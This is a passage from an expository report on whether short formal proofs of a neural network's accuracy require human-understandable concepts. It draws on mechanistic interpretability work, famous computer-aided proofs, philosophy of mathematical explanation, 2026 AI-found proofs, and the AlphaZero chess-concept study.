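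The new explanation also explains a pattern unrelated to the proof. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that networks learn some types of matrix far more often than others of the same size. The smallest ρ-set for the most common four-dimensional type has five arrows and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other four-dimensional type has ten arrows and needs 100 neurons. Ranking all the types by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the same order of frequency that Chughtai and colleagues found.

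### From one task to the other

Gross told Filan that the symmetry Yip found in the addition networks is in some sense the same as the one in the group networks, and that it inspired the study of the group networks. In the addition networks, a neuron's output phase is the sum of its two equal input phases. Combining rotations adds their angles, so the natural counterpart for matrices is for a neuron's output matrix to be the product of its two input matrices. Wu and colleagues guessed this relation by analogy and then confirmed it in the weights.

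Later theory suggests that the relation results from training. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed an idealised form of training for networks that square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. They proved that, for any finite group, training almost surely drives each neuron towards a single type of matrix, with the output matrix proportional to the product of the input matrices. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes the ρ-set account as unifying the two earlier explanations.

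The analogy shortened the search for the proof, not the proof itself. The verifier only needs the labels and the weights.

### Where the checking goes

In the group proof, as in the max-of-four proofs, most of the checking goes into the comparison with the real network. Ignoring constant factors, the work for m = 128 neurons and |G| = 120 rearrangements is:

| Task | Growth of the work | Size for S₅ |
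|---|---|---|
| Finding the idealised network's lead | m × \|G\| | 15,000 |
| Limiting the distance to the real network | m × \|G\|² | 1.8 million |
| Brute force | m × \|G\|³ | 221 million |

The symmetry reduces the calculation of the lead from 14,400 inputs to one, but it doesn't apply exactly to the real network. To bound the distance between the real network and the symmetric one, the verifier still computes the output of every neuron in both networks for every pair of inputs. It saves work only after that, because it doesn't calculate 120 logits for each pair. Instead, it measures the size of the difference between the two sets of neuron outputs and calculates the largest effect that a difference of that size could have on any logit. Wu and colleagues also derived a looser bound that avoids going through the pairs, so the work grows only as m × |G|.

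This part of the proof has little to do with permutations. Gross told Filan that he had expected the fiddly matrix bounds from the max-of-four proofs to be specific to that task, but that exactly the same ones came up in the addition and group studies. He compared them to the statistical tests in an experiment, which stay much the same whatever the hypothesis is. In his view, an explanation of a network has to cover both how anything could compute the answer this way and how these particular weights do so approximately. For the nonlinear layer of the addition networks, he thought the question about the weights had become the main bottleneck, since the proof already takes little more work than reading the weights and the list of inputs once.

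Researchers worked out all of these proofs by hand, and the difficulty of writing them is an earlier obstacle for larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* calls it the key bottleneck. Yip and colleagues likewise called their approach highly labour-intensive and said it would need automated tools to be practical.

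## Can a mathematical proof be short and still not be understood?

Mathematicians know of many proofs that are correct but hard to understand. Some fit on a page, while others fill dozens of hard drives even though the idea behind them takes a minute to explain.

### A page of equations

A Boolean algebra is any system that obeys the usual laws of "or" and "not". In 1933, Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define one. Two of them make order and grouping irrelevant when "or", written +, joins several terms. Herbert Robbins proposed a slightly simpler replacement for the third:

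n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Here n means "not". For decades, nobody could prove that Robbins's equations define the same systems as Huntington's. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) recounts that the logician Alfred Tarski worked on the problem and gave it to students and visitors.

EQP, a program William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, settled the question in October 1996 after about eight days of searching. McCune announced the result in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (1996). The program didn't have to derive all of Boolean algebra, because earlier researchers had found conditions that would be enough, as Veroff (2002) explains in *Robbins Algebra*. One is that the system contains two elements c and d for which c + d = c.

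EQP works by substituting equations into one another. With the variables renamed and reordered, the Robbins equation is

n(n(n(a) + b) + n(a + b)) = b

Now let a be n(x) + y and let b be n(x + y). By the same equation, the term n(n(a) + b) is then equal to y, which leaves

n(y + n(n(x + y) + n(x) + y)) = n(x + y)

This step is easy to check, but it gives no hint of why anyone would want the result. After a series of such steps, the proof that McCune published in 1997 reaches

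x + x + n(n(x + x + x) + x) = x + x

which has the form c + d = c. In a Boolean algebra, x + x + x is just x, "x or not x" is everything, and the opposite of everything is nothing. So the long term is zero in disguise, and the proof consists of building a zero before anyone knows that the system has one. A person can check every line of the proof without noticing this.

People soon rewrote EQP's proof. McCune published simpler versions, and Bernd Dahn revised the argument for human readers in 1998. Louis Kauffman redrew the equations with nested boxes in place of n to make repeated patterns easier to see. Fitelson (1997), in *Proof of Robbins' Conjecture*, used the software Mathematica to follow the substitutions. But all the proofs known by 2000 still built on EQP's, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Robbins equation*.

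EQP's proof of the Robbins theorem was short from the start, and people came to understand it better mainly because its presentation changed. At least in mathematics, it is a counterexample to the idea that finding a short proof requires understanding the subject first. The comparison with networks is imperfect because the theorem covers infinitely many systems, so there is no brute-force proof whose length could be compared with that of EQP's proof.

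### Proofs that no one can read through

The four-colour theorem is the opposite case. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by assuming that some map needs five colours and considering the smallest such map. They showed that this map must contain at least one of more than 1,400 arrangements of countries. A computer then took over a thousand hours to confirm that each arrangement can be replaced with a smaller one without making the map colourable with four colours. The result would be a smaller map that needs five colours, which contradicts the assumption that the original was the smallest.

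The plan of the four-colour theorem's proof is clear, but nobody can go through all the cases by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what counts as a proof. Mathematicians had expected to be able to survey a proof, meaning to read it from beginning to end and see that it holds. They accepted this one partly because they trusted a machine, which Tymoczko considered closer to trusting an experiment. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it one. In his view, a better way of checking extends mathematics without changing it.

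Shortening the proof did little to settle the dispute. In 1997, Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published a version with 633 arrangements, less than half as long, but checking the cases still required a computer.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem has a much longer proof, which takes up almost 200 terabytes. The problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². This is possible for the numbers 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825. Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed this in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), using 800 processor cores for about two days. Their program split the problem into a million cases and showed that no such colouring exists in any of them.

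Anyone can understand how the search worked, and many programs can check its result, but the proof doesn't explain why the limit is 7,825. A brute-force proof about a network has the same weakness, since it establishes the network's accuracy without explaining what causes it.

### The same theorem at different lengths

The size of the triples proof also depends on its format. Heule and colleagues compressed it to a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the full version. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes expanding a reconstructed proof from 175 terabytes to 389 by converting it to a format that spells out more of each step. The extra detail made the proof easier to check by letting a simple, formally verified checker run with at most 67 megabytes of memory.

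Much larger differences come from the logic itself. George Boolos gave a striking example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). It uses a function f with three rules:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

Suppose that 1 has some property D, and that whenever a number has D, so does the next number. It follows that f(5, 5) has D, where f is a function that takes two positive whole numbers and returns another. The conclusion seems obvious, but f grows extremely fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2^x, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, so f(3, 3) is 2^(2^2). Already f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos.

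Boolos showed that in first-order logic, which allows general statements about numbers but not about properties of numbers, any derivation from these premises needs at least as many symbols as that tower's value, more than any physical object could hold. In second-order logic, which also allows general statements about properties, the derivation takes about a page. A number is called reachable if it has every property that 1 has and that always passes from a number to the next. Induction then shows that f(n, x) is reachable whenever n and x are. Since 5 is reachable, so is f(5, 5), and it must therefore have D.

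Here the shortening depends on reachability, a concept people can name, which fits the idea that short proofs need nameable insight. However, Benzmüller and colleagues reported in *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022) that theorem-proving programs could find short proofs of Boolos's inference, discovering the intermediate results themselves, once people had supplied suitable abbreviations.

Kurt Gödel published a general result of this kind in 1936. An example is the sentence "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for whole numbers and a googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. If such a short proof existed, the sentence would be false, and this could be proved in Peano arithmetic by checking the short proof. Both the sentence and its opposite would then be provable. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent,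 the sentence is true and has no short proof. It does have a long one, which consists of going through every shorter string of symbols and showing that none is a proof of the sentence. In a stronger system that takes the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom, the argument above proves the sentence in a few lines.

Everyday formal proofs show a milder version of the effect, since a step that a person would leave out can take up much of the proof. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow discusses a famous theorem whose proof comes down to one formula. The proof requires that a computer can evaluate the formula quickly, which Fortnow considers so obvious that he didn't mention it when he wrote up the proof in 2025. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, this step is very complicated.

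Gross and colleagues avoid most of these problems by counting arithmetic operations instead of symbols. But the result still depends on what mathematics one may use without adding to the count. Their row-diff inequality needs a proof only once, as part of the general argument Q, and then saves work on every network. A stronger theorem could justify a program that needs even fewer operations.

### Why nobody knows which proof is shortest

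One can always find the shortest proof of a provable statement by listing all strings of symbols in order of length and checking whether each one is a proof. For mathematics in general, there is no way to calculate in advance how far the search must go. If there were, one could decide whether any given statement is provable by searching that far. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every statement.

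Claims about a network's accuracy are easier in this respect, since the brute-force proof sets an upper limit on the length. But the number of shorter candidates is astronomical. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could find a proof of at most a given length. Computer scientists now classify this task as NP-complete, which means that its solutions are easy to check and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem with easily checked solutions. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. In 2001, Alekhnovich, Buss, Moran and Pitassi showed that for the standard systems of propositional logic, even estimating the length of the shortest proof to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

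A discovery of October 2026 improved the known methods slightly. Fortnow describes it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). One consequence is that if a machine can check a solution in T steps, another can search for one in about

2^(T × (log log T)³ / √log T)

steps. As T grows, this eventually beats trying all 2^T possibilities. Taken at face value, though, the formula only does so once T has more than a hundred million digits. For the 2²¹ operations of a sub-cubic proof about a max-of-four network, it gives no saving.

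This means nobody should expect a routine method for confirming that a proof can't be shortened, which is one reason the link between length and understanding still lacks a lower bound. A clever person or program could still find the shortest proof about a particular network.

### What makes a proof explanatory?

Marc Lange's favourite example starts from the keypad of a calculator. Pick a row, column or diagonal of the digits 1 to 9 and type it forwards, then backwards, to get a number such as 123321 or 159951. There are sixteen such numbers, and all of them are divisible by 37. One can prove this with sixteen divisions, but the result then looks like a coincidence. A better proof observes that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they have the form a, a + d, a + 2d. The number is therefore

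111,111a + 12,210d = 1,221 × (91a + 10d)

and 1,221 is 3 × 11 × 37. On Lange's account, which he set out in 2014, a striking feature of a theorem calls for explanation. The striking feature here is that all sixteen numbers behave alike, and the second proof explains it by treating them all alike. Going through the cases can't do this, however few there are.

The two proofs correspond closely to the brute-force and compact proofs of a network's accuracy. The second is also shorter, but Lange doesn't think that brevity makes a proof explanatory. He argued in 2009 that proofs by induction, many of which take only a few lines, usually explain nothing. Such a proof shows that a formula holds for 1 and that it holds for each number if it holds for the one before. The proof could just as well start at 5 and work in both directions. If the proofs from 1 and from 5 both explained the formula, the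 case of 1 would help explain the case of 5 and the case of 5 would help explain the case of 1, which is circular. Alan Baker replied that the proof from 5 is worse because it adds a needless second direction.

Mark Steiner proposed a different test in 1978. Under it, a proof is explanatory if it depends on a characteristic property of the thing it is about, and if changing that property while keeping the idea of the proof gives a new theorem. For example, if √2 were a fraction, there would be positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b². But the prime factor 2 appears an even number of times in a² and an odd number of times in 2b², so the two can't be equal. The same argument works with 3 or 5 in place of 2.

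Some proofs about networks do well on Steiner's test. The convexity argument for the max-of-four networks still works for sequences of twenty numbers, and the symmetry argument of Wu and colleagues carries over from one group of permutations to another. But only the general argument can be adapted this way, because every number in the record of calculations for a particular set of weights would change.

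In "Understanding Proofs" (2008), Jeremy Avigad treated understanding as a collection of abilities, such as filling in missing steps, picking out the main idea and using the method on a new problem. On this account, one person can understand a proof that another doesn't, and someone can have only some of these abilities for a given proof.

Fortnow gives an example in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a difficult manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow had none. He only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a new proof of it. He could verify the proof long before he had the abilities that Avigad describes.

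### Is comprehension compression?

Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, holds that "comprehension is compression". On this view, a scientific theory is a computer program that generates the observations, and it explains them only if it is shorter than they are. The shorter the program, the better we understand the observations. He also argues that some mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than themselves. The structureless noise in a network may be a modest example, if Gross and colleagues are right that it has no short explanation.

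The view fits the formula for the keypad numbers, which replaces sixteen facts with one. But the triples proof is a problem for it. The software that produced those 200 terabytes is tiny in comparison, so the proof is highly compressed by Chaitin's measure, yet nobody understands why the limit is 7,825. The measure counts a program's length but not its running time, so a short program that tries every possibility counts as high compression even though it explains little about what it finds.

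Proof length avoids this problem because it counts every step, but it leaves out the general argument Q, so a fast program would score well even if it rested on an enormous, incomprehensible theorem. Chaitin's measure has the opposite flaw, and neither measure accounts for the reader. A single line can be enough to convey the symmetry argument to someone who knows group theory, but other readers may need a chapter. We therefore can't infer the abilities Avigad describes from the length of a text.

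A defender of compression can answer that human memory is limited, so anything a person understands must be compressed somehow. This is plausible, but it implies only that compression is necessary for understanding, not that it is sufficient.

### The machine proofs of 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, as Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026). His co-author Bill Gasarch complained in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that most of the manuscripts, and perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts, but he expected people to produce enlightening versions eventually.

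The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic puzzle about satisfying many logical conditions at once, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it independently. The page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that a Claude model found the core algorithm without human input, and it rates human understanding of the paper as "some parts". Within days, by the time Fortnow wrote about the refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass credited ChatGPT with extensive help but said that the main ideas were their own.

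O'Donnell and Kintali made their proofs simpler for readers partly by not aiming for the best bounds. Researchers who write compact proofs make a similar trade when they accept a lower accuracy bound, but they do it to save computation.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has been harder to understand. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). There was no paper, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

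People could nevertheless describe the plan almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the result. Michael Rubinstein's 265-page guide, presented in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that also leaves a crucial bound unproved. After two weeks, it is too early to tell whether a readable proof exists. For now, the proof resembles one about a neural network, where the idealised model takes little space and the error terms fill the rest.

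The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that authors can now make progress on important problems without understanding them. Every submission to the 2027 conference therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. This lets the organisers look for understanding in what an author can do, much as Avigad would, instead of inferring it from the paper.

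### Who reads two million multiplications?

Each sub-cubic proof about the max-of-four networks contains about 2²¹ arithmetic operations. A person reading one operation per second without breaks would need 24 days to finish it, and more than a year to finish the cubic proof. Both kinds of proof are short by the standards of this research, but nobody could survey either in Tymoczko's sense. A reader who finished one would have seen only additions, multiplications and comparisons.

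People read the program and the general argument Q, which contain all the ideas. In this respect, a compact proof is like the proof of the four-colour theorem, which has a readable plan and a large number of cases for the computer to check. Shortening the trace leaves the computer less to check, but it may make the program and Q harder to read, since the cubic program is easier to explain than the sub-cubic ones that replaced it.

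So far, people have written the readable part by hand, which is why it is readable. A machine could write it instead, and might group inputs in a way that saves work but matches no concept a person would think of. It might justify the grouping with a chain of substitutions like EQP's or with millions of lines of Lean. Neither would add much to the proof's length, since even 17 million lines are few compared with a trillion weights.

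## Does any step of a short proof depend on a human concept?

If a machine can shorten a proof by grouping inputs in a way that matches no human concept, the proof needs the grouping but not the concept. There are three views on whether this is possible:

- On the concept view, shortening a proof requires insight that a person can state.
- On the structure view, it only requires that the network treats some inputs or parts alike, or ignores some, whether or not anyone can say what they have in common.
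- On the teaching view, the insight is structural, but people can learn it afterwards.

The teaching view adds to the structure view and doesn't compete with it. Gross has said things that support all three.

### Concepts, structure and symmetry

In their abstract, Gross and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as "techniques for reverse engineering model weights into human-interpretable algorithms". If short proofs require interpretability in this sense, they require algorithms that people can understand, as the concept view holds. But this is the field's goal, and a proof may not require meeting it in full. In discussing noise, Gross and colleagues also speculate that there is often no short, human-interpretable description of why small errors don't build up, and conclude that such errors may be a problem in practice. This follows only if short descriptions that people can't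 interpret are also lacking, because a proof checker could use those just as well.

The structure view fits the broad sense of symmetry that Gross described to Filan in 2025. Filan had pointed out that networks trained on addition or permutations are likely to show symmetry because those tasks are symmetric, whereas language doesn't seem to be. Gross replied that mathematicians usually think of symmetry as rotations and reflections, but that the addition network's symmetry seemed to consist of simpler parts, which he also expected to find in language.

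One can put these parts in symbols. Write f for the network's output. A detail u of the input is irrelevant if changing it to u′ makes no difference:

f(x, u) = f(x, u′)

Two cases count as the same if a known change g to the input has a matching effect g′ on the output:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

In the addition networks, g might add 1 to the first number, which raises the correct answer by 1. In a real network, both equations hold only approximately. Gross added that an irrelevant detail is irrelevant in the same way across all the cases that the network treats alike. Capitalisation, for instance, might make no difference for thousands of words. If N inputs fall into K groups of this kind, a proof can run the network on K representatives and use the rest of its computation to confirm that the groups are correct.

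Gross thinks that any network that generalises must have structure like this. A network can only be right about inputs it never saw in training if they resemble the ones it did see and the differences don't matter. This is a good argument that the similarities exist, but it doesn't show that a proof can confirm them with little computation. The noise in the max-of-four networks suggests that this may not be possible. The idea was also untested on language models when Gross described it. His project on them was four weeks old and had not yet examined which features interact.

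### Taking the numbers away

We can test which view fits the max-of-four proofs by relabelling the tokens to remove their meaning and seeing which proof steps fail. This test and the conclusions drawn from it are original to this report.

We can replace the numbers 0 to 63 with 64 arbitrary symbols, changing only the labels on the rows and columns and leaving the weights' values the same. We then order the symbols in a list and define the correct answer as whichever of the four input symbols comes last in it. The new version doesn't specify that the symbols stand for numbers or how far apart they are.

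The program for the cubic proof still runs, because it only has to determine whether two tokens are the same, which of two comes first, and how many come before the maximum. In the earlier example, the maximum was 50, the last token was 20, and 45 of the 50 smaller tokens passed the test. If 50 becomes ⊕ and 20 becomes ◇, 50 symbols still come before ⊕ in the list, the same 45 pass, and the count of correct sequences is still 6,075.

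The sub-cubic program also uses gaps. In the new version, a gap of three means three places earlier in the list. For each possible last token, the program goes through the list once and tracks the highest and lowest attention scores so far. This gives it the extremes for every group of small tokens without searching each group separately. The saving depends on the order of the tokens, not their sizes.

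The low-rank proofs also pass. Their error limits come from singular values, sums of squares and differences between entries, none of which change when the rows and columns of a table are reordered. Every strategy therefore gives exactly the same accuracy bound as before.

So the proofs use the order of the tokens, not the idea of size. They would work just as well for a network that picks the latest of four dates. The original network wasn't given any sizes either, and had to learn the order from the correct answers.

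Gross and colleagues come close to the same conclusion in an appendix. They remark that their proofs reveal little about what the network is doing before they introduce the low-rank approximations, mostly that something varies more in one direction than in another. Even in the low-rank proofs, the idea that the network attends more to larger tokens is visible only "if we squint a bit". The general argument also contains few concepts. They describe the proof of a lemma about what happens when two tokens swap places as algebraic manipulation "with no deep insight".

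The test is limited because any formal proof would pass it if enough structure were carried over. A checker only compares symbols, so renaming them consistently can't affect the result. The test is informative when it shows how little structure a proof needs. The proof for the max-of-four networks needs only an order, while a proof for a network that adds would also need the addition table. The verifier for the permutation networks takes the group as one of its inputs, so it could work from a table of which symbol results from combining which two, with nothing to indicate that the symbols stand for rearrangements of objects.

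### What counts as having a name?

A defender of the concept view can reply that the test removed the human concept of size but kept another, the concept of an order. Anyone can grasp that of any two symbols, one comes first, and that if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c.

This objection is fair, so the max-of-four proofs can't refute the concept view by themselves. The program needs only the list, and it works whether or not anyone thinks of the list as an order. But the structure that shortens these proofs most happens to be one that people already have a word for. A clearer test would need a proof that depends on structure without a familiar name.

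The opposite problem is that any finite structure can have a name. One could list two million sequences that a network treats alike and call them "florps". If this counts as stating the insight, every short proof depends on something nameable, and the concept view is true but empty. It helps to distinguish two senses:

- Something is *weakly nameable* if one can attach a label to it, if necessary by listing everything the label covers.
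- Something is *strongly nameable* if a person can state it briefly in concepts, recognise new instances without the list, and use it to predict what the network will do.

The concept view is worth debating only if it means strong nameability. Order is strongly nameable because someone who knows that the network favors symbols later in the list can predict its answer to a sequence they haven't seen.

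Other parts of the max-of-four proofs are harder to classify. The general argument behind the cubic proof relies on a second order, which has little to do with the first. For each combination of maximum, last token and wrong answer, the possible third tokens are ranked by how strongly a sequence filled with copies of each would favour the wrong answer. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the wrong answer was 7.5 points behind when the sequence was filled with 49s and 17.7 points behind when it was filled with 48s, so 49 ranks as more harmful. With a different wrong answer, the ranking might be reversed. The name "order of harmfulness" would describe only the ranking's role in the proof, not what the harmful tokens have in common. The argument doesn't depend on what they have in common. It requires only that the tokens can be ranked, which they can be because the ranking compares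 scores.

The table of gaps is a better candidate for structure without a concept. The sub-cubic program reads a separate gap for each of more than 6,000 combinations of maximum, last token and number of tokens below the maximum. A person who understands the mechanism can explain why gaps are needed and why most of them are small, but nobody has given a rule that explains why the gap should be 3 for one combination and 4 for the next. The entries come from a search. The table as a whole has a name, but its entries are strongly nameable only if someone can predict them.

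One can object that the table merely fills in the details of an idea that people do have, namely that tokens far enough below the maximum can't do much harm. If the program used the same gap everywhere, it would still give a valid bound, though perhaps a lower one. The difference between the two bounds would measure how much the unnamed detail adds.

Even an accurate name can also mislead, because researchers can often find information in a network's internal activity that the network doesn't use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the interpretation of networks with the history of neuroscience and warn against treating an interpretable part as a mechanism. They cite work showing that language models encode linguistic properties that aren't needed for the task they were trained on. An accurate name for such a property would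 add nothing to a proof about the network's answers.

Hu and colleagues also discuss sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. When researchers train several of them separately, the individual features can differ between runs, but the subspaces they occupy (each the set of all combinations of certain directions) recur. People usually name the features rather than the subspaces. A proof might need only the subspace, because it could compute what happens inside it and bound the effect of everything outside. If so, a stable but unnamed structure would shorten the proof, and the named features would be one of several ways to describe it.

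### Is "it only needs structure" an empty claim?

The structure view faces a problem of its own, which the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 against Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. We know the pattern of relations among its parts, but not what the parts or the relations are like. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about that world. Any 64 objects can be put in a row, in any sequence, and the relation "further to the left" then orders them. The claim that some relation orders the objects is therefore true of any 64 objects, and we learn from it only how many there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

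The same trick works on any network, however chaotic, because its inputs fall into two groups, the ones it gets right and the ones it gets wrong. For a typical max-of-four network, one group contains about 13,000 sequences and the other contains the rest. If a proof could assume these groups, it would give the exact accuracy immediately. So if the structure view is only that a short proof needs a network whose inputs fall into groups, every network meets that condition.

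The requirement that a proof take little computation to check rules this out. Before a proof can use the two groups, the checker has to confirm that each sequence belongs in the group the proof assigns it to, and the obvious way to do that is to run the network on all 16.8 million sequences. A short description of the groups doesn't reduce this work. "The sequences that this network gets right" describes one group exactly, but checking which sequences belong to it takes as long as brute force. The structure view should therefore be that a short proof needs a grouping that a checker can confirm from the weights with much less computation than running the network on every member.

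This version is not trivial, because some systems have no such grouping. One example is a lookup table that holds a separately chosen answer for each of the 16.8 million sequences. The checker learns nothing about one entry by reading another, so it has to read half of the table to guarantee an accuracy of 50%. The best proofs for the table therefore lie on the straight line between the empty proof and brute force, and it is a substantial claim that a network lies above that line.

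Philosophers who defend structural knowledge against Newman's objection usually restrict which relations count, for example to natural or physically real ones, and then have to explain what makes a relation natural. Requiring that a structure be checkable in few steps restricts the relations without appealing to what people find natural or meaningful. This requirement depends on which operations count as a single step. If "run the network on every input" counted as one step, any structure could be checked in few steps. But the practice of counting additions and multiplications comes from how computers work, not from human concepts.

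The answer also has a loophole. A program could compare a network's 8,320 weights with a stored copy, return 99.92% if they all match, and return 0 otherwise. It would take only a few thousand operations, and its bound would be valid for every network. The general argument Q would have to establish that the stored weights give 99.92%, and it could do this by containing the whole brute-force calculation. Since Q doesn't count towards proof length, the proof would count as short even though it relied on the trivial grouping. Quick checking therefore answers Newman only if Q is short as well. Gross and colleagues' arguments meet this condition, since they take up a few pages and apply to any network of the same design.

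The definition of a compact proof does not guarantee that every grouping that takes little enough compute to check is also simple enough for a person to state. A defender of the concept view could accept the points above and still claim that this is always the case, but the table of gaps is a small piece of evidence against that claim.

### Finding a proof and checking it

People used concepts to find the max-of-four proofs. Without the idea of a larger token, Gross and colleagues might never have thought to group the small tokens.

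Since Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms in 1938, philosophers of science have distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is correct. The relabelling test is only about justification. It shows that no step of the check uses the idea of size, but not whether anyone could have found the proof without it. When Gross called reasonably short proofs "understanding-complete", he was talking about finding them, so the test doesn't contradict him.

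In this case, however, a program could recover the order without human help. In the largest rank-one part of the attention-score table, the vector for the attended token rises steadily from token 0 to token 63. If the symbols were shuffled and no list gave their order, sorting the vector's 64 entries would restore it, though possibly in reverse. The sorting requires no information about what the order means. Whether programs can find the rest of a proof this way is a question about automated discovery.

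Even if the concept view were right about how short proofs are discovered, it would be a claim about the people or machines that search for them. One searcher could find a program by thinking about size, and another could find the same program by sorting columns of numbers. The checker would do the same work in both cases.

### Can people learn the structure afterwards?

On the teaching view, it matters less whether the searcher had a concept, because people can acquire one later. Gross takes a similar view when he hopes that compact proofs can be translated for people. This hope depends on the assumption that people fail to follow a long explanation mainly because they can't hold it all in mind. He suggested separating the part about the idealised model from the part about the errors, and producing explanations at several levels of detail so that readers can pick a version short enough to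 learn.

The best evidence that people can learn from a machine's internal structure comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. They asked whether it had concepts that human players lack, and whether the best players could learn them.

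They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for solving some task and contains no irrelevant information. To test usefulness, they checked whether passing the concept on to another agent helps that agent with the task. For example, a person who has grasped what a beak is can use it to identify birds. This definition is close to strong nameability, except that nobody has to put the concept into words.

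The researchers represented each concept as a vector v in the network's internal activity. To find one, they solved

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Minimising this sum tends to make most entries zero, which keeps irrelevant information out. Because AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, the method draws on both. It looks for concepts that explain a plan of several moves as well as concepts that apply to a single position.

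The researchers then filtered the concepts for novelty and teachability. To test for novelty, they compared the space of internal activity from AlphaZero's own games with the space from human games, and kept concepts that contained information found only in the space from AlphaZero's games. To test for teachability, they tried to teach each concept to another AI system that didn't know it, and kept the concepts that helped that system.

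The researchers picked positions that illustrate each of the remaining concepts. Four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions, first tried to find the best moves in such positions. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations, and finally tackled further positions. All four got better at finding the moves that AlphaZero would play. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and keep playing on the kingside, the half of the board where the kings start the game. AlphaZero instead makes a quiet queen move to regroup its pieces on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

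The players' comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that conveying such knowledge may require new language, so they relied instead on the players' ability to generalise from examples. Applying a concept is therefore a separate ability from putting it into words, since the grandmasters could apply one that nobody had put into words for them.

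The study is good evidence that humans can learn some of the structure that machines find, but it can't show how much. The teachability filter had already removed concepts that another AI system couldn't learn, and the method only looks for concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activity. With four players, it is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning specific concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues observe that many of the concepts combine familiar chess ideas in unusual ways. A grandmaster who already knows those ideas may learn such a concept much more easily than a person could learn a pattern in a language model's weights.

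It also matters that the players were learning chess plans. A plan has a purpose, and a strong player can see whether it worked. Much of what shortens a compact proof is a numerical fact, such as how little the tokens' vectors differ along some coordinate. Nobody has tested whether teaching people such facts helps them predict what a network will do.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, who also worked on the chess study, argue that people and machines use different concepts, so human words won't always fit what a network has learned, and that people should coin new ones. To demonstrate the idea, they added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vector for that word. One word made the model's answers longer, and another made them more varied.

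People already know what length and variety are, so the demonstration shows that a new word can control a model, but not that it can teach people an unfamiliar concept. In a follow-up later that year, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain their new words. Some explanations contained what the researchers called machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that affect the model in the same way as the new word although people see no connection in meaning. A label can therefore work reliably for a machine without being meaningful to people, which is weak nameability without strong nameability.

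Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say a good new word should be general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to convey something precise. A word for a single entry in the table of gaps would not be general enough, because it would apply to one combination of tokens in one network. A word for the harmful tokens would be reusable, but it would convey little until someone found out what those tokens have in common.

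## Can machines find the structure without people interpreting it?

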